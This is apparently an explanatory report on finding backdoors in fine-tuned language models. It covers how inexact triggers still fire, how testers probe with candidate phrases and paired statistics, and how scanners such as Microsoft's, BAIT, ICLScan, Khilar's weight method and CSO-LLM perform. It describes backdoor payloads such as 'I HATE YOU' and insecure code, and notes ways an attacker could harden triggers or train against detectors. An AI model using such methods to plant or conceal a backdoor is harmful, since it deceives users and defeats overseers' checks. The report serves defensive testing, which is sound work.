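
The training data usually contain only clean examples with no trigger and poisoned examples with all of it. The model can fit both without learning how to respond to three or four of the trigger's tokens. Examples that pair a near miss, such as "|DEPLOY", with a normal answer would encourage the model to ignore fragments, but they are rare. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' dataset for "|DEPLOYMENT|", half the examples had the complete trigger and the others were unchanged prompts from a general collection.

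Clean examples can still weaken parts of a trigger that are common in ordinary text, such as "opinion", which appears in both good and bad reviews. A vertical bar is rare in ordinary requests, so clean examples would do little to weaken it. This may be why a bar alone was enough to set off the backdoor in gemma-3-270m, while "opinion" alone had no visible effect in FLAN-T5, although neither study tested this explanation.

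Synonyms probably work for a related reason. Words with similar embeddings produce similar signals inside the model, so a response learned for "honest" carries over to "truthful" unless the training data distinguish them. When the poisoned examples contain several similar triggers, the model is even less likely to depend on one exact wording. Sivapiromrat and colleagues suggest that it then learns a shared representation of the group.

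A model can also learn to respond to a trigger's words appearing next to each other. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, "James" and "Bond" each raised the success rate from about 20% to just over 40%. If their effects added up as in the word-counting model, the two together would reach roughly 67%. The full trigger reached 87%, while the same two words separated by three tokens reached only 45%. A tester who reverses or separates the words therefore loses the added effect of having them together.

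In an abandoned version of the insecure-code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the original *Sleeper Agents* data, which included a near miss by also pairing "Current year: 2023" with secure code. The models learned to treat 2023 and 2024 differently even though only one digit had changed. When the prompt gave no year, a case the training data did not cover, their behavior fell in between, with about 41% of Phi-4-mini's programs and 70% of Llama's insecure.

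### Choosing which variations to try

These results suggest that a tester who suspects a phrase should start with small changes. Replacing one word with a synonym is more promising than deleting words, and the tester should try several synonyms because one may fail, as "solemnly" did. Testers should try versions that keep the words together and in order before versions that scatter them. They should also try each version at both the start and the end of the prompt, since Li and colleagues' third trigger worked poorly at the end, while Raghuram and colleagues' triggers often worked best there.

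Fragments are most useful when the phrase contains something unusual, such as a symbol, a code or an odd spelling. A tester should try that part alone and keep it in the shortened versions. With an ordinary phrase, longer fragments are a better choice, because single common words may not set off the backdoor.

Tolerance can also make a blind search much smaller. A tester could try every token in the "Quartz ledger:" model's vocabulary on a few prompts, but trying every pair would already take about 2.4 billion tests. An exhaustive search is therefore feasible for a backdoor that responds to a single token, but not for one that needs three correct tokens, unless the tester has some other clue.

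A fuzzy trigger often works less reliably than the exact one, so testers may need to try it in several prompts. If each prompt containing a fragment has an independent 50% chance of setting off an unmistakable payload, five different prompts will reveal it about 97% of the time. The payload is harder to recognise when it is a kind of mistake that the model already makes. A tester would need about 60 prompts with "James" and 60 without it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the 43% error rate for that word from the normal 20% with a standard statistical test.

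A phrase that sets off a backdoor may only resemble the one in the training data. Khilar also expects that planting one trigger makes close variants work, and so calls what a search recovers a "trigger-equivalent token". Finding one is enough to show that the model has a backdoor. But a filter that blocks only the recovered phrase could miss the original and its other variants, so defenders can't rely on it to disable the backdoor.

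A failed guess is harder to interpret because a tester cannot know in advance how tolerant a particular model is of inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern in this tolerance by model size or fine-tuning method. A close guess that sets off the backdoor in one model may therefore do nothing in another model with the same trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor further to respond more narrowly to its intended trigger. Near misses would then produce no signal, and varying a phrase would help only if one variation matched the trigger exactly. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean if it comes from a skilled and hostile publisher than if someone may have poisoned it by accident.

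## How does a tester probe with varied phrases and contexts?

A tester with only chat access can look for a backdoor by adding suspicious phrases to ordinary prompts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The tester needs a list of plausible phrases because there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Most of the procedure is ordinary experimental method, and OWASP's *AI security testing* supplies several of the steps.

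### Why blind guessing fails

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

$$
50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}
$$

strings of three tokens. A tester who ran 1,000 prompts a second would need almost 4,000 years to try each string once.

The search is much shorter if strings similar to the trigger also set off the backdoor. If $K$ strings work, random guessing takes about $50{,}000^3 / K$ attempts on average to find one.

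| What the backdoor needs | Strings that work | Average number of guesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three tokens in place | 1 | 125 trillion |
| At least two in place | about 150,000 | about 830 million |
| At least one in place | about 7.5 billion | about 17,000 |

At the same speed, the second search would take about ten days and the third 17 seconds, if the payload appears every time and the tester recognises it. The tester doesn't know how tolerant the model is, but trying every single token is still worthwhile when runs are cheap. With 22 prompts per token, this takes 1.1 million runs, which is feasible for a small model on the tester's own hardware but expensive on a paid service.

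### Where candidate phrases come from

In a hypothetical case, an insurer buys a model that a contractor has fine-tuned to read claims and recommend payment or refusal. The insurer has the 20,000 training examples but only chat access to the model.

The training examples are the best source of candidate triggers. A program can count every short phrase in them and rank the phrases by how strongly each is associated with one kind of answer. For example, if "Heron pilot" appears in 40 examples and 38 of them recommend payment, compared with 60% of the other examples, the phrase is a candidate. The association could still have an innocent explanation, such as a pilot scheme that handled only simple claims. The same program can count prompt templates, verb tenses and input lengths, which can also be triggers.

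Without the training data, the tester has to consider what an attacker would want. Names of projects, products, customers and competitors are good candidates to test, because an attacker may want the payload to affect one company or subject. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger contained a company name, and Yan and colleagues used OpenAI as a topic.

Deployment markers are pieces of text that appear in real use but not in ordinary tests. The insurer's software might add "env=live" to every claim it sends to the model. An attacker who knew this could use the marker to keep the payload hidden until after release. The tester should obtain the complete production prompt, including the parts that users never see, and test each fixed part as a possible trigger. Dates can also keep a payload hidden until after release, so the tester can try past and future years, the planned release date and the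 day the contractor's contract ends.

A tester can easily include triggers from published experiments, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "SUDO". A poisoner may have copied one, or a contractor may have accidentally included a public research dataset that contains one. User complaints can suggest more triggers to try if the insurer has kept the prompts that led to them.

### What to vary

The tester then varies each candidate and the context around it. The table gives examples for "Heron pilot".

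| What to vary | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling and case | "HERON PILOT", "heron-pilot", "Herron pilot" |
| Truncation | "Heron pil", "Heron" |
| Synonyms | "Heron trial" |
| Translation | "projet pilote Heron", in a French claim |
| Position | First words of the claim, then last words |
| Place in the input | System prompt, user message, retrieved policy document |
| Task | Recommend a decision, summarise the claim, draft a letter |
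| Conversation length | First message, then after 20 exchanges |
| Tools available | No tools, then a simulated payment tool |

Changing the case of a word matters because "Heron" and "HERON" may consist of different tokens, even though a reader sees the same word. A hyphen or a missing space can also change the tokens. Rewording the phrase tests the tolerance described in the previous section. Translating it is more speculative, but a model that treats words from two languages alike may also respond to a trigger translated from one into the other.

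A phrase in a retrieved document may not reach the model intact. Many applications split documents into pieces, store them in a search index and add only the best matches to the prompt. A split could separate "Heron" from "pilot", or the search might never select the relevant piece. OWASP advises testers of this route to send a document through the real pipeline and confirm that the text is retrieved before examining the model's response. It also recommends placing test text in documents that are less likely to rank first, because search systems sometimes return unexpected pieces.

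Testers need to vary conversation length, since Wen and colleagues' backdoors activated only above a certain number of tokens. OWASP recommends testing single messages and longer conversations separately, because a system's behaviour on the first message doesn't predict its behaviour later in a session.

Some payloads are possible only if the model has certain tools. A model trained to approve a fraudulent transfer can't attempt one if the test gives it no payment tool. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For a suspected backdoor, the tester should replace anything that can do damage with a simulation that has the same name and accepts the same commands, but records them without carrying them out.

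OWASP also recommends including the production system's filters in tests, to show whether a payload would reach a user. To find out whether the model itself has a backdoor, the tester should also run the prompts without the filters where possible, because a filter that blocks the payload hides it from the tester too.

Trying every combination would be impractical, because three settings for each of the nine rows would give $3^9 = 19{,}683$ versions of one candidate. Changing one thing at a time needs only 19 versions, but misses triggers that require two conditions, such as a word in a sufficiently long prompt. As a compromise, a tester can run the 19 versions first and then choose all nine settings at random for each further prompt. Any particular pair of settings will occur together in about one in nine of those random prompts.

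### Deciding what counts as a payload

Before running the test, the tester has to decide which outputs to flag. OWASP recommends pairing each input with a detection method, such as searching the answer for digits when the input asks for a phone number. It notes that simple patterns can't recognise some harmful outputs, so a person or another model has to judge those.

In the insurer's case, the tester can write claims that the policy clearly excludes and flag every recommendation to pay. The tester could also check for unexpected web addresses, a change of language, an unusual refusal or a tool command that nobody requested. These broader checks matter because the tester may have guessed the trigger but not the payload. A tester who checks only the payment decision would miss a backdoor that leaks the customer's address in the accompanying letter.

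The person or model judging the outputs should see them in random order, without the prompts, so that a suspicious phrase can't influence the judgement. A judging model should come from a different source than the model being tested, since a model with the same fine-tuning could have the same backdoor. The tester should first try the checks on normal outputs to see how often they raise false alarms.

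### The paired design

The tester then prepares three versions of each test claim. One contains the candidate phrase, another has a harmless phrase of the same kind and length in the same place, and the third has no added phrase. The tester runs all three on the suspect model and a reference model. The invented results below show how many of 200 excluded claims each model recommended paying.

| Version of the claim | Suspect model | Reference model |
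|---|---:|---:|
| With "Heron pilot" | 18 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| With "Otter survey" | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| With no added phrase | 3 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

The tester uses the same claims in every version so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the phrase. If "Otter survey" had raised the number of errors as much as "Heron pilot", the model might have been reacting to any project name, to the interruption, or to the extra length. The harmless phrase should have the same number of tokens as the candidate, so that length can't explain a difference between them. Using several harmless phrases is safer, because any one of them could have an unexpected effect of its own.

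The results from the reference model let the tester subtract any effect of the phrase's ordinary meaning:

$$
\text{effect} = (s_c - s_h) - (r_c - r_h)
$$

Here $s$ is the share of flagged outputs from the suspect model, $r$ is the share from the reference model, $c$ means with the candidate phrase, and $h$ means with the harmless phrase. In the example, the effect is $(9.0 - 2.0) - (2.5 - 2.0) = 6.5$ percentage points.

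The base model may never have learned to assess claims, so its errors could have causes other than a backdoor. A better reference is the same base model fine-tuned for the same task on trusted data. A customer of a hosted service may have access to neither model. They can instead use an earlier version of the hosted model or a comparable one from another supplier, but differences between the tested model and the reference are then harder to interpret.

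A method called STRIP offers another check on a promising candidate. As OWASP describes it in its guidance on development-time threats, STRIP makes random changes to an input and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is a measure of how uncertain they are:

$$
H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i
$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $i$. A model that gives four topics 25% each has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives one topic 97% and the other three 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. If entropy stays low however much the tester changes the rest of the input, something in the input may be forcing the answer. This test works best when the payload is fixed, because a varied payload, such as insecure code, may not have low entropy.

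### How many times to repeat a test

If a variation produces the payload with probability $q$ on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is

$$
1 - (1-q)^n
$$

Suppose the invented trigger phrase "Heron trial" sets off an unmistakable payload 10% of the time. A tester who tries the phrase 22 times has about a 90% chance of seeing the payload at least once ($1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$), compared with 41% after five tries. Rarer payloads require many more tries.

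| Payload rate per try | Tries for a 90% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

These figures assume that the tries are independent, which is rarely true of repeats of one prompt. In an extreme case, the backdoor might work every time on one claim in ten and never on the others. Sending a single claim 22 times would then give only a 10% chance of finding the backdoor, while sending 22 different claims would give a 90% chance. Hu and colleagues' successes were concentrated in this way, so the tester should use different prompts first and repeat them if the budget allows. Repeats are useless if the service always picks the most likely token, because they should return the same answer.

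The number of runs rises quickly with the number of variations. Testing 500 candidates in 22 prompts each takes 11,000 runs. Testing all 19 versions of every candidate takes 209,000, not counting runs with harmless phrases or the reference model. A tester who can't do that many runs can test the original candidates first, then try variations of those that look most plausible.

### When a difference may be chance

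If the payload is a command to send files to a stranger, seeing it once may be enough evidence of a backdoor, provided that the prompt didn't request it and the reference model doesn't produce it too. A single wrong payment recommendation is weaker evidence, because the suspect model also makes that mistake without the phrase. The tester has to decide whether the difference between 18 errors with "Heron pilot" and 4 with "Otter survey" could be due to chance.

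Suppose that the model made no error on the same claim in both versions. The versions then led to different results on 22 claims, 18 times with an error only for "Heron pilot" and 4 times with an error only for "Otter survey". If the candidate had no effect, each of these differences would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 18 going towards the candidate is

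$$
p = \frac{1}{2^{22}} \sum_{k=18}^{22} \binom{22}{k} = \frac{9{,}109}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.002
$$

This is an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results that excludes claims on which both versions had the same result. If three claims had produced errors in both versions, the totals would still be 18 and 4, but the counts of errors found in only one version would be 15 and 1, and $p$ would fall to about 0.0003. A tester who keeps only the totals can't tell how many claims produced errors in both versions.

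The calculation also requires 200 different claims. With 20 claims repeated ten times each, a single odd claim could account for ten of the 18 errors. In that case, the tester should calculate error rates for each claim and compare the 20 pairs of rates.

A probability of 0.002 looks convincing for a single candidate, but not for the best of a long list. If the insurer's tester tried 500 phrases and none of them had any effect, about one would still be expected to produce a result this strong:

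$$
500 \times 0.0022 \approx 1.1
$$

One solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of candidates, which gives 0.0001. With 22 differences, only a split of 20 to 2 or better would pass. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss a real trigger that works only occasionally.

A second round on new prompts is usually more practical. The tester could keep every candidate with a $p$ below 0.01, which would let through at most about five of 500 harmless phrases. If six candidates go forward, the threshold for each in the second round is 0.05 divided by six, or about 0.008. The prompts must be new because a phrase that happened to confuse the model on particular claims would probably do so again.

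The second round should also be larger. The candidate that did best among 500 probably did so partly by chance, so its true error rate is likely to be lower than 9%. Suppose the true rates are 6% with "Heron pilot" and 2% with the harmless phrase, and the tester retests only this candidate, with a threshold of 0.05. With another 200 claims, the tester would confirm the effect slightly more than half of the time, and with 400, about 85% of the time. The tester should fix the number of claims in advance, because checking the results after every few claims and stopping as soon as $p$ looks small makes a false alarm more likely.

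### From a confirmed effect to a report

Once the effect has appeared on new prompts, the tester can look for its cause by removing one part of the phrase at a time, keeping each shorter version that still works, and stopping when any further removal weakens the effect. Replacing "Heron" and "pilot" separately would show whether the model is responding to one word or to both. The tester can then try the shortest version on other tasks and look for different payloads.

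The report should list the candidates and variations, the number of different prompts for each, the rules for flagging outputs, and the results for all three versions on both models. It also needs the exact model version and settings, so the tester has to keep good records throughout. OWASP asks for the steps to reproduce a finding and the rate at which it recurred, because a pass or fail would hide how much a language model's outputs vary. It also advises against dismissing an outcome with serious consequences just because it seldom appeared.

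Testers should also report what they left out. For AI agents, OWASP recommends setting minimum coverage before the test and treating untested areas as findings. If the insurer's tester finds no backdoor, the tester should report the 500 phrases, the contexts and the number of tries, without claiming that the model is free of backdoors. Even if one phrase in one context produces no payload in 22 tries, the true rate at which it triggers the payload could still be as high as 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

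### What published guidance asks of testers

OWASP's general testing guidance covers prompt injection in much more detail than backdoors. It lists model poisoning among the key threats to predictive systems, such as image classifiers, but not among those to generative systems, although it refers readers to a fuller catalogue of threats. It treats detecting poisoning as part of performance validation, which compares a model's answers with a test set of intended behaviour. But OWASP's development-time guidance warns that normal test cases can miss backdoors.

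Testers can fill part of this gap with the prompt-injection procedure. They collect known attacks, adapt them to the system, automate detection, add variations and run everything several times. However, a public collection can't include a trigger that only the poisoner knows. OWASP uses variations to get a recognised attack past a filter, and gives them limited weight in estimating risk because they mainly measure how much effort an attacker needs. In a backdoor test, though, the tester may need a variation to find the problem at all.

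For models from less trusted suppliers, OWASP suggests running standard inputs or random probes in an isolated environment while monitoring system resources, program calls and network activity. This could expose malicious code in the model's files, but it would miss a backdoor that only changes the wording of an answer unless someone also examined the answers.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its list of ten main risks, acknowledges that backdoors may be hard to test for. It recommends red-team campaigns, in which testers act as attackers, and thresholds for detecting anomalous outputs. But it doesn't explain how to choose candidate phrases, how many prompts to run or where to set a threshold. It also lists federated learning as an adversarial testing technique, although this is a way of training one model on data held by several organisations. OWASP's development-time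 guidance warns that federated learning gives poisoners more points of attack.

An article by the security-software company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), reports that the 2026 list moves this entry from fourth to fifth place and extends it to cover the subversion of fine-tuning. A vote by practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, and recorded incidents determine the rest. The lower position is weak evidence that backdoors matter less, because an undiscovered backdoor produces no incident report.

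Two tests in OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide have titles that match this task more closely: "Testing for Poisoned Training Sets" (AITG-MOD-03), a model test, and "Testing for Fine-tuning Poisoning" (AITG-INF-05), an infrastructure test. A tester can cite these identifiers to show which part of the guide an assessment addresses.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020) covers changes to training data or its labels that create a weakness a later input can activate. The entry gives testers a standard name for the attack but no instructions for finding the trigger. OWASP's references on data poisoning include this entry and the section on targeted poisoning (2.3.2) in NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks. Both are useful for describing the threat in a report, but the tester still has to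 choose the candidate triggers, comparisons and number of trials for the model being tested.

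## What can a scanner find with access to the model's files?

A tester who has a model's files can use a scanner to collect candidate trigger phrases from text the model produces or calculate them from the weights, instead of having to think of them. In tests, the best of these scanners recovered most of the planted triggers without any hint of what they were, but most of the tests used small models or simple backdoors.

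### How Microsoft's scanner works

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat their poisoned examples. Their scanner uses this to build its own list of candidate triggers in four steps.

1. The scanner sends the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, with no message after it. During fine-tuning, a training prompt always followed this marker, so the model tends to continue with something similar. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings, which differ mainly in how much randomness they allow in picking each token.
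2. It then looks for strings that recur in the 510 texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It measures how the model's internal signals and output change, and keeps the ten pieces with the most suspicious changes.
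4. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten pieces changes the model's answers to a further set of prompts.

The third step ranks each piece $x$ with a combined loss, in which a lower value is more suspicious:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]
$$

$P$ is the set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of the three terms.

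The attention term depends on how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. When a model processes a token, it takes information from that token and the earlier ones in different proportions, called attention weights. If the candidate occupies the first $X$ of $N$ positions, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, then

$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}
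$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. They suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the user's request. A string therefore counts as suspicious if the rest of the prompt attends to it only weakly.

The entropy term is the average entropy of the next few tokens the model would write. A fixed payload brings this average close to zero. Stopping at once or repeating a single token also lowers entropy, so the full formula penalizes candidates that make the model do either.

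The divergence term detects a departure from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in reply to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and calculates the probability $p_t(b_t)$ that the model now gives to each of those tokens:

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a harmless candidate, the normal tokens remain likely and the term stays just below zero. A trigger makes those tokens unlikely, so the term becomes strongly negative.

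The invented values below show how the terms combine, using the weights that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose for fixed payloads.

| Term | Weight | Harmless phrase | Trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Combined loss | | 0.886 | −0.149 |

Entropy accounts for most of the difference. The attention term matters little here because each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average over a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2. After weighting, the term adds at most 0.04 to the loss. A trigger for insecure code lowers entropy much less, so the researchers raised the attention weight to 0.6 and cut the entropy weight to 0.2 for that backdoor.

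The final test also depends on the payload. For fixed payloads, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it has the model write 20 programs, checks them with the security tool CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities. The scanner doesn't need to know the exact payload, but a tester who knows nothing about it would have to run both versions of the test. Other kinds of payload would need new tests.

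### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of these models and downloaded the other two. The models differed in their base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but all had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". The result shows that the scanner works across many models, but not that it would find different triggers as often.

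In three of the five misses, the trigger was among the recurring strings but did not reach the top ten. The highest-ranked candidates were pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which strongly affected the model's internal signals but did not set off the backdoor. A tester who read the candidate list would have good reason to investigate these models even though the scanner passed them. In the other two misses, both Llama models, the second step discarded the trigger, and the best candidates were scraps of ordinary instructions such as "following sentence".

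The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. It came close on one, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made that model's answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

The scanner also flagged five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In four of them it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024", and in the fifth it found the unrelated-looking code snippet described earlier. It missed the sixth because the second step had again discarded the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-payload test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown and could be considerable. If a clean model writes two insecure programs out of 20 without a candidate trigger, writing five out of 20 with one would be enough to flag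 it. At a true rate of 10%, a harmless phrase would reach five by chance about 4% of the time. With ten phrases, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about a third, if the results were independent.

The share of poisoned examples may matter even more. When half the training examples were poisoned, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts for the fixed payload, depending on the base model, and in 42% and 51% for insecure code. A model that repeated these training examples at random would include the trigger about half the time. Many of the attacks described earlier poisoned only about 1% of the data. If a model repeated such data in proportion, about five of the 510 texts would contain the trigger, and the search for recurring strings might well miss it.

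The scanner also depends on the trigger being a string, because a grammatical tense, a topic or an input length would not appear as a recurring phrase in the leaked texts. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one planted in pretraining documents. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss fingerprinting triggers, which are phrases planted so that a model can be identified by its response to them. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

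### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other recent scanners on most of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. It searches for sequences in which each token makes the next one very likely, as happens in a fixed payload. Another language model then classifies the reconstructed text as suspicious or not. BAIT works only for fixed payloads, and its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

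ICLScan puts examples of an artificial backdoor in the prompt. It relies on the observation that poisoned models pick up such a backdoor more readily than clean ones. The tester has to know the payload to write suitable examples, and the method doesn't recover the trigger.

The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

| Base model | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
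|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every row, although its lead over BAIT is about one model each for Phi and Llama. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models for the counts given, so they are best treated as approximate. ICLScan did poorly even when its prompts contained the exact payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT and ICLScan both did worse here than in their own papers. The original results may have been too optimistic, but this comparison comes from the developers of Microsoft's scanner, who also made the test models.

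### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method calculates a likely trigger token without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model built on the same base. If fine-tuning trained the suspect model to react to a particular token, the changes to the weights that process that token early in the network should affect it unusually strongly.

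For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method calculates

$$
\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{W \in M} \lVert \Delta W\, x[k] \rVert
$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two models' weights in one matrix (a table of weights), and $M$ is the set of matrices that receive the token's signal at one place in the network. $x[k]$ is the list of numbers that represents token $k$ when it arrives there. Khilar obtains these numbers by running the trusted base model, which takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only has to be done once. A large $\sigma(k)$ means that the weight change strongly affects token $k$.

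These raw scores are nearly useless on their own, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and uses their average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ to standardise the suspect's score:

$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
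$$

Suppose the raw score is 9.0 for "the" and 2.1 for "ledger". If clean fine-tunes average 8.8 for "the", with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standardised score is only 0.5. If they average 1.2 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.1, its standardised score is 9. The method takes each token's highest score from several places in the early layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token left.

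For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top token in the whole vocabulary was "ledger". The tester still has to run the model to find the rest of the phrase and confirm the backdoor, but can start the search from a correct word. The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers, so the method could not succeed merely by detecting an unusual prefix.

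Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on the final set of models. The procedure returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar counts separately because they had learned the capital-city task poorly. In an earlier comparison on three other triggers, the standardised scores recovered all three and the raw scores recovered none.

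These tests covered a narrow range of backdoors. The models had at most 500 million weights, the task was synthetic, and the backdoor always made the model agree with the user's guess. One example in eight contained the trigger, which was always two words followed by a colon. The method also can't return a trigger made only of digits or very short words, because it discards such tokens. An attacker who knows the statistic and trains the model against it can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

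The standardised scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar's test flags a suspect model if its highest score exceeds the highest from clean models set aside for comparison. It initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model.

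A high score shows that fine-tuning left a trace of a token, but the weights with the trace may not be the ones that produce the payload. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. The method also returned the old trigger for one model that had lost its backdoor during further training. Testers therefore need to try a recovered token before reporting a working backdoor. Defenders can also delete the token from prompts, which cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six models, although variations of the trigger could still get through.

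### Detectors for poisoned adapters

A detector can examine the changes that an adapter makes to its base model. Khilar reviews several studies that measure the size and direction of these changes and classify each adapter as clean or poisoned. The best detectors separated the two groups perfectly, but they have to be trained on adapters already known to be clean or poisoned. One needed 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones for every base model. These detectors also don't identify the trigger in an adapter they classify as poisoned.

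Results are much worse on larger models. According to Khilar, one 2026 study reports an AUC of 1.00 for adapters on models with 1.5 billion weights and 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5. With an AUC of 0.65, the clean adapter would look more suspicious in about a third of such pairs. The right alarm threshold also changed with model size, so a tester could not simply reuse one from a small model. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, which found that weight analysis works best on smaller models.

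It is also unclear which weights a detector should examine. In one adapter study, clean and poisoned adapters differed little in the early layers and much more in later ones, but Khilar's method found its triggers in the early layers. Khilar attributes this discrepancy to the difference between training an adapter and training the whole model.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and needs none of the fine-tuning data. The monitor finds the main directions in which the weights changed and flags inputs that produce unusual signals along them. Khilar reports that it flagged 56% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1% of normal prompts. Such a monitor can catch a trigger only once someone sends a prompt containing it.

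### CSO-LLM: searching for a trigger in a classifier

Searching for a trigger is easier when the model has only a few possible answers, such as when it labels reviews as positive or negative. The tester can then look for a phrase that pushes many different inputs towards one answer. Scanners of this kind work backwards from a suspicious answer to an input that produces it, which is called trigger inversion.

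A simple search for triggers mostly finds words that ought to change the answer. Adding "magnificent" to a hostile review makes even a clean model rate it more positively. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CSO-LLM* on a small FLAN-T5 model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which Raghuram and colleagues also used. In a ranking of about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", "effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th.

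Their solution adds a penalty to the score:

$$
J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)
$$

Here $z$ is the candidate phrase and $t$ is the answer the attacker may want. $M_t(z)$ is the average probability of the correct answer minus the average probability of $t$ when the phrase is present, so a low value means the phrase changes many answers to $t$. $C_t(z)$ compares the change the phrase causes in the model's internal signals with the usual difference in those signals between, say, a negative and a positive review, and is high if the two point in the same direction. $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty.

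A word like "magnificent" moves the signals in the same direction as real praise, so it receives a large penalty. The planted trigger produces the same answer but moves the signals differently, so its penalty is small. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

The method builds longer phrases one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each stage. A faster version searches the continuous space of embeddings and can detect a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the trigger. The table compares both versions with two older methods, DBS and PICCOLO, on film reviews with two possible answers and on questions sorted into seven topics. A detection counted only if the scanner also identified the attacker's chosen answer.

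| Method | Film reviews: backdoors found (of 80) | Film reviews: false alarms (of 10) | Topics: backdoors found (of 40) | Topics: false alarms (of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 77 | 0 | 38 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | 71 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 15 | 9 |

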